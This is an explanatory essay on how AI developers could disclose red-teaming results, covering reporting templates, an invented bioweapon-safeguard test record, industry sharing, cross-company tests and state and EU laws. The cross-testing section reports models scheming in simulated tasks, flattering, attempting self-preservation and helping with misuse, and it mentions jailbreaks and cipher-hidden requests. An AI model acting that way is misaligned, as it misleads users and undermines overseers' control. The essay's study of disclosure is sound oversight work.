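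Political changes have also interrupted the work, which company disclosure can't fix. The executive order lasted less than 15 months. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI action plan that called for much the same kind of red-teaming as the CAMLIS exercise. According to The Decoder, the plan also directed NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" and "climate change" from its AI risk framework. A company that had built its tests around those categories could reasonably doubt that the next version would last.

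That instruction also reflects a disagreement about what counts as harm. Kennedy and colleagues note the criticism that popular lists of harms are too general for most exercises, because norms and values differ between the places where people use a system. A country that bans a type of political speech and one that protects it may want opposite answers from the same model. People disagree much less about whether a chatbot should help someone make a nerve agent. So standards will probably come first for weapons and hacking, even though the security reasons for secrecy are strongest there. Standards for bias and misinformation will probably come later because testers agree less about what counts as harm, although they could publish more of their work.

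### Open research and computer security

Secrecy is probably not the main obstacle to a shared standard, since open academic research hasn't produced one either. Researchers regularly publish their attack methods, and often their prompts and code too. Yet evaluators had tested leading models on few of the benchmarks in the review cited by *HELM Safety*, and Chouldechova and colleagues found ambiguous definitions of success even in published studies. Researchers usually get more credit for inventing a new attack than for repeating someone else's, and nobody has the authority to make them all use the same method.

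Company records would still be useful. Academics rarely see unreleased models or learn which fixes worked, so a standards committee can't learn much about either from their papers. If every developer published its full record, the committee would have far better evidence, but it would also have to reconcile many incompatible tests.

In computer security, organisations usually keep their red teams' findings private, but NIST still included controls for red-team exercises in its Special Publication 800-53. AEF-1 sets similar rules for outside testing of AI. A committee can write rules like these from experience, without seeing any company's failure rate.

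It's much harder to agree on a common measure of how well a model resists attack when companies withhold details of their red-teaming. To choose a sensible minimum number of attempts, for example, a committee would want to see how results change after 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts on several companies' models. Companies seldom publish these figures for human red-teaming, so the committee has to guess, ask for them in confidence or leave the number out, as the proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8 does.

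## Ways to share findings without publishing everything

Most of what other testers need from a red-teaming record, such as the number of attempts and the rule for counting a success, is neither dangerous to publish nor worth much to a rival, so companies can share it while keeping their attacks secret. They can fill in a standard reporting form, swap findings privately with other developers, test each other's models, or report to a government that keeps the details confidential. These methods reach different audiences, and some leave the public knowing very little.

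### Reporting templates

A reporting template is a list of questions that every developer answers in the same order, which makes a missing answer easy to spot. The simplest one for red-teaming has four items. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues proposed that every report should at least cover:

- the resources the exercise used
- whether it succeeded, judged against goals the company had set beforehand
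- the fixes that followed from the findings
- any other relevant tests of the same model

They also wanted developers to name the important risks that testers had knowingly left out. A company could do all of this without revealing any attacks.

The four items don't include the testers' instructions, which later research suggests are important. Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) and found 13 ways that instructions and their setting differ, including length, how precisely they name a risk, and whether they define harm. The researchers then rewrote five real sets of instructions to cover three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five open-weight models, for 22,500 attacks in all.

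Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions gave examples and less often when they defined the harm. Very general and very specific instructions both did better than those in between. These effects may not carry over to human testers. The study also used the examples and definitions already in the five original texts and didn't vary each one separately, so it's hard to be sure which feature made the difference. Still, a company that publishes a success rate without describing the instructions omits a factor that may have affected it. If the instructions are too sensitive to publish, the company can describe them along the 13 dimensions.

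STREAM, the checklist mentioned earlier for chemical and biological benchmarks, is a much more detailed template. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, list 28 things that a system card should disclose about each test. They consulted 23 outside experts, some at leading AI companies. The items include the threat model, the number of questions and how long staff had to consider the results before release. A system card gets one point, half a point or nothing for each item. The score covers only the reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the company describes it properly.

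STREAM lets companies withhold details in two ways. A company has to include an example question, but it can black out the dangerous words. It also loses no points for leaving out a hazardous or proprietary detail if it gives that detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and the system card includes a statement from that body. Readers then know that someone outside the company has looked at the withheld detail.

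There is little evidence yet on whether companies will use STREAM. The three system cards that Reed and colleagues scored predate it, so the scores are only a baseline. Of the 23 applicable criteria, eight were fully met by at least one card, another eight were only partly met by any card, and seven were met by none. No single card came close to at least partly meeting 16 criteria on any test. On their best-reported tests, Google DeepMind at least partly met only 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and Anthropic 11 of 23. Each company could therefore improve its reporting considerably just by disclosing the kinds of details a competitor had already disclosed.

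One of their examples shows how a missing explanation can mislead. OpenAI's o3 and its older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which they chose one answer from a list, so o3 looked no better than o1. SecureBio, which developed the test, later made both models pick out every correct answer, a harder task. This time o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but not that the easier one might hide an improvement. (SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method.)

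STREAM's first version doesn't cover red-teaming. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of its items to carry over but warn that they wouldn't be enough. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a template from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is a closer fit. A developer first states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind. It then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work (including red-teaming results), plans regular retests and decides whether all this is sufficient. The institute recommends that outsiders gather or assess the evidence, and it sees value in publishing the final justification, with redactions if necessary.

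All of these forms let a company that runs five exercises report the most flattering one in full and never mention the other four. The *Evaluation Cards* (2026) template addresses this with questions about unreported tests, limits on publication and the company's policy on information hazards.

It also has a place to record cryptographic commitments, which let a company prove later that it didn't change a secret test. The company runs its prompts, plus some random text to prevent guessing, through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. It publishes the code before testing starts. The code doesn't reveal the prompts, but an auditor who later sees them can recompute it and confirm they haven't changed. However, a commitment wouldn't reveal an exercise that the company never registered.

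### A completed template

The form below is for an invented exercise in which a developer tests whether its safeguards stop a new model from helping a beginner make a biological weapon. Most of the items come from STREAM and are adapted to red-teaming, with added items on effort, instructions and fixes.

| Item | What the company publishes |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A person with no biology training, an ordinary account and a few thousand dollars. *Withheld: the pathogens and steps tested.* |
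| Result that would have changed the decision | Useful help on six or more of the 60 requests would have delayed the release. The company gave this rule to a government institute before testing. |
| Model and access | A near-final version with all safeguards on. The company changed one filter afterwards. |
| Testers and instructions | Eight biologists and four jailbreak specialists. One page of instructions, with a definition of harmful help but no examples. |
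| Effort | Three weeks and 1,440 hours in all. 50 attempts at each of 60 requests, or 3,000 attempts. |
| Attack methods | Role play, requests split over several messages, and one new technique. *Withheld: all prompts and any description of the new technique.* |
| Example request | "What equipment would I need to *(withheld)*?" This was about average in difficulty. |
| Results | Useful help at least once on 4 of 60 requests (6.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 16%), and in 9 of 3,000 attempts (0.3%). |
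| Judging | Two biologists who weren't testers read every conversation separately. Their kappa was 0.78, and a third settled disagreements. |
| Fixes | The company retrained the filter that screens replies. Testers repeated the nine successful attacks 20 times each, and none worked. |
| Time and disagreement | Staff had eight working days to consider the results. One of six reviewers wanted two more weeks of testing. |
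| Outside check | The government institute read everything withheld and confirms that the summary is accurate. |

Readers can see that the model passed narrowly. If the company tried another 60 requests and the underlying attack success rate was still 6.7%, the model would fail the test about one time in five. The retest covers only nine known attacks, so it provides little evidence of how the new filter would handle a different one. Readers could also compare the number of attempts per request with that in another company's report.

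An attacker would learn that the safeguards sometimes fail and that a new technique exists, but not what the technique is or which requests it worked on. Since even that would help an attacker somewhat, a company might reasonably wait for the fix before publishing. The form does less to prevent embarrassment, because the 6.7% figure is public.

Templates are probably the most direct way to create a public norm because anyone can see who has filled one in. McCaslin and colleagues point to the reporting checklists that became common in medicine and machine learning. Machine-learning conferences can require a checklist from anyone who submits a paper, but nobody has the same power over system cards. A big customer might have nearly as much power if it refused to buy without a completed template.

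### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Developers can also share findings with each other and nobody else. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to do this. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* lists three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks or ways to poison a model's training data.
- Threats of unauthorised access to a model or manipulation of it, including who might attack and how.
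- Capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with weapons or hacking, or acting autonomously.

The pilot includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes. If Microsoft found a new jailbreak, for example, Google could add it to its own red-teaming exercises.

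This arrangement addresses most of the reasons for secrecy. The attack stays within a small group, customers and journalists don't hear about it, and the rules limit what a competitor can do with it. The Frontier Model Forum says it also built legal and technical systems to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The agreement deliberately covers only serious risks that are distinctive to advanced AI, so a finding that a chatbot gives worse mortgage advice to people with foreign names would probably fall outside it.

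It's much harder to tell whether the agreement works. The Forum says the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but its account of the agreement doesn't describe any of them. It also doesn't include the number of findings shared, how many came from each company, how quickly the others acted, or how much of the material came from red-teaming. The Forum's description would fit one company contributing nearly everything while the others mostly listen, or all six sharing regularly and fixing flaws within days.

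The Forum could publish summary statistics without revealing how any attack works. To use invented figures, it might report that members shared 40 jailbreaks in a year, that 31 worked on at least one other member's model, and that the typical fix took 12 days. Such a report would give outsiders some idea of how often a jailbreak for one model works on others and whether the agreement is worth copying.

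The agreement can create norms among its members, and some of what they learn may reach the public through the Forum's guidance, but the agreement currently does little for a university or a developer outside the group. The Forum plans to include other frontier companies and is exploring how to share with governments. Coordinated disclosure could reach more people. Majumdar and colleagues suggest a centre that routes reports by tag. Meta, for example, would automatically receive any report tagged "Llama 3.3".

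### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, so neither had to reveal an unreleased one. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards so that the other could study how the models themselves behaved.

OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 put a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, resisted jailbreaks, made up facts, or schemed in simulated tasks. The Claude models were good at keeping hidden instructions secret, but OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini resisted jailbreaks better. On questions designed to catch made-up facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and got more wrong.

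Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery, attempts at self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. It found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to go along with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and weapons.

Anthropic pointed out that neither set of results was a precise comparison, because each company had built its tests around its own models. The companies also used separate tests rather than a shared protocol. But the exercise weakens the argument that competition makes such openness impossible, since each company published results that made some of its own models look worse than a rival's. It is weaker evidence that companies could be as open about unreleased models, where they have much more to hide.

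### Joint tests with governments

Government institutes can see more than competitors can because they don't sell models. The US and UK institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, and OpenAI's o1 that December. They published reports on both. The institutes disclosed that their testers could routinely get around the Claude model's built-in safeguards, but they didn't publish the attacks.

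*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) reports that, in more recent testing, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the two governments' red-teamers non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers found several kinds of weakness, including universal jailbreaks and ways to hide a request in a cipher, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. This is some of the clearest evidence that confidential testing leads to fixes. The companies got the full details, while the public got a list of the types of flaw. The security reasons for secrecy support roughly this division.

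The most useful exercise for shared methods may be one that needed no company secrets. In 2025, participants from nine members of the international network of government institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Singapore led the work. The institutes used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both people and an AI judge assessed the replies.

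The safeguards' effectiveness and the AI judge's reliability both varied by language. The institutes concluded that translations need to fit the local culture, that human reviewers need clearer guidelines, and that evaluators should test a judge's instructions before relying on it. A standards committee can use these lessons directly, and they are safe to publish because none of them would help anyone attack a model. But tests on open-weight models can't measure how well a company's monitoring or account bans work, so this approach serves only part of red-teaming's purpose.

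One outside evaluator can also assess several companies. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report* and let it publish without needing their approval. Those terms are better for readers than most of the embedded evaluators' contracts described earlier, though companies may be less willing to offer them to evaluators with deeper access.

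### The European Union's code of practice

Governments can also require companies to disclose information. The EU's AI Act requires companies to conduct and document adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show they comply.

A company that signs the code gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, a report on each new model by the time it goes on sale. Companies acting in good faith can get a short extension if they submit an interim report. In the full report, the company explains how it ran and scored its tests, how it drew out the model's abilities and, where relevant, how the scores compare with people's. It also includes at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which are much more informative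 than a few examples picked by the company.

The AI Office gets the full report, except for any redactions that national security law requires. A company has to publish at most a summary, and only if it is necessary for assessing or reducing large-scale risks. The company can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

Reporting to the AI Office deals fairly well with the commercial and security reasons for withholding details, provided companies trust the office to protect their reports. It could also help with standards, because officials will be able to compare how several companies test for the same risk, which outsiders mostly can't do. They could publish the range of practice, such as the lowest and highest number of attempts per request, without naming the companies. The code doesn't require them to, so the comparison may stay inside the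 AI Office.

### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on public documents. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework as well as the transparency reports described earlier. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

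The law lets a company redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe "the character and justification" of each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original text for five years. Readers therefore know that something is missing and roughly why, information that many outside evaluators haven't been free to give them.

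However, this rule applies only to what a company removes from a document. A company that never puts the testers' hours in its summary has redacted nothing, so it doesn't have to justify the omission. Requiring every summary to include a short list of facts would close much of this gap.

The penalties are also modest. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of the large developers. Bad publicity may worry companies more. The law could still strengthen a testing standard if one existed, because large developers must explain in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices.

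New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law, but it gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required companies to keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. This would have nearly required them to keep a full red-teaming record, though not to publish it. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's.

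Illinois's SB 315 adds audits. An auditor can read a company's whole record in confidence, so an audit can give the public some assurance without revealing attack prompts or trade secrets. But without an agreed standard for red-teaming, an auditor may have little to check the record against except the company's own safety framework. If the company promises only "extensive testing" in that framework, almost any red-teaming exercise will pass.

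### Voluntary reports to the G7 and the White House accord

The G7 has a reporting framework that asks companies to describe their safety practices in public. It grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which the G7 began in 2023. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) studied its first round. Companies answer 39 questions, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes the answers. By late November 2025, 24 organisations had taken part, including nine from Japan and seven from the US.

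The framework's stated aims include making companies' practices comparable, but the first reports were too different to compare. They ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Some described the whole company, while others mixed company policy with details of particular models. Organisations described their red-teaming programs but rarely gave figures such as error rates. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which asked whether a company did something but not how.

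Their study also helps explain why voluntary reports stay vague. Companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than smaller companies with fewer resources, relying instead on links to documents they had already published. Companies may also resist a format that makes reports easier to compare if it would expose gaps in their practices. In separate interviews by University of Tokyo researchers, participants objected to a proposal to score or rank the reports. This suggests that companies worry about embarrassment even when they are describing general policy, which involves no attacks and few trade secrets.

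The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary too, and nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord may already have had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its November agreements with outside assessors.

### Who sees what

| Arrangement | What the public gets | What an authority gets | What the company may withhold |
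|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A summary, if necessary for assessing or reducing large-scale risks | A detailed report on each model | From the public, sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards. From the AI Office, only what national security law requires. |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments for each new model | Regular summaries of risks from internal use, and reports of serious incidents | From published documents, trade secrets and details affecting cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that other laws protect. The company must describe and justify redactions. |
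| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Incident reports within 72 hours | Broadly the same as in California |
| G7 reporting framework | Answers to 39 questions | The same answers | Anything, since taking part is voluntary |

The EU code and California's law differ mainly in how much detail about testing the authorities get. The EU code gives officials enough to compare methods, while California's law mostly gives the state summaries. Neither gives the public the six parts of a red-teaming record.

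Companies that operate in all these places could end up writing several overlapping reports. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide from the think tank IAPS, offers a single format for reporting the risks of internal use under the EU code and the California and New York laws. Regulators would get as complete a report as reasonably possible, and the public would get a redacted summary. The guide recommends following STREAM where it applies, so that readers can compare companies, and encourages regulators or the Frontier Model Forum to write standard templates. Under the guide, companies would report red-teaming, among other tests, after a major jump in a model's abilities. A regulator that adopted such a template could require companies to include the number of attempts and the rule for success in the public summary, while keeping the prompts in the confidential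 report.
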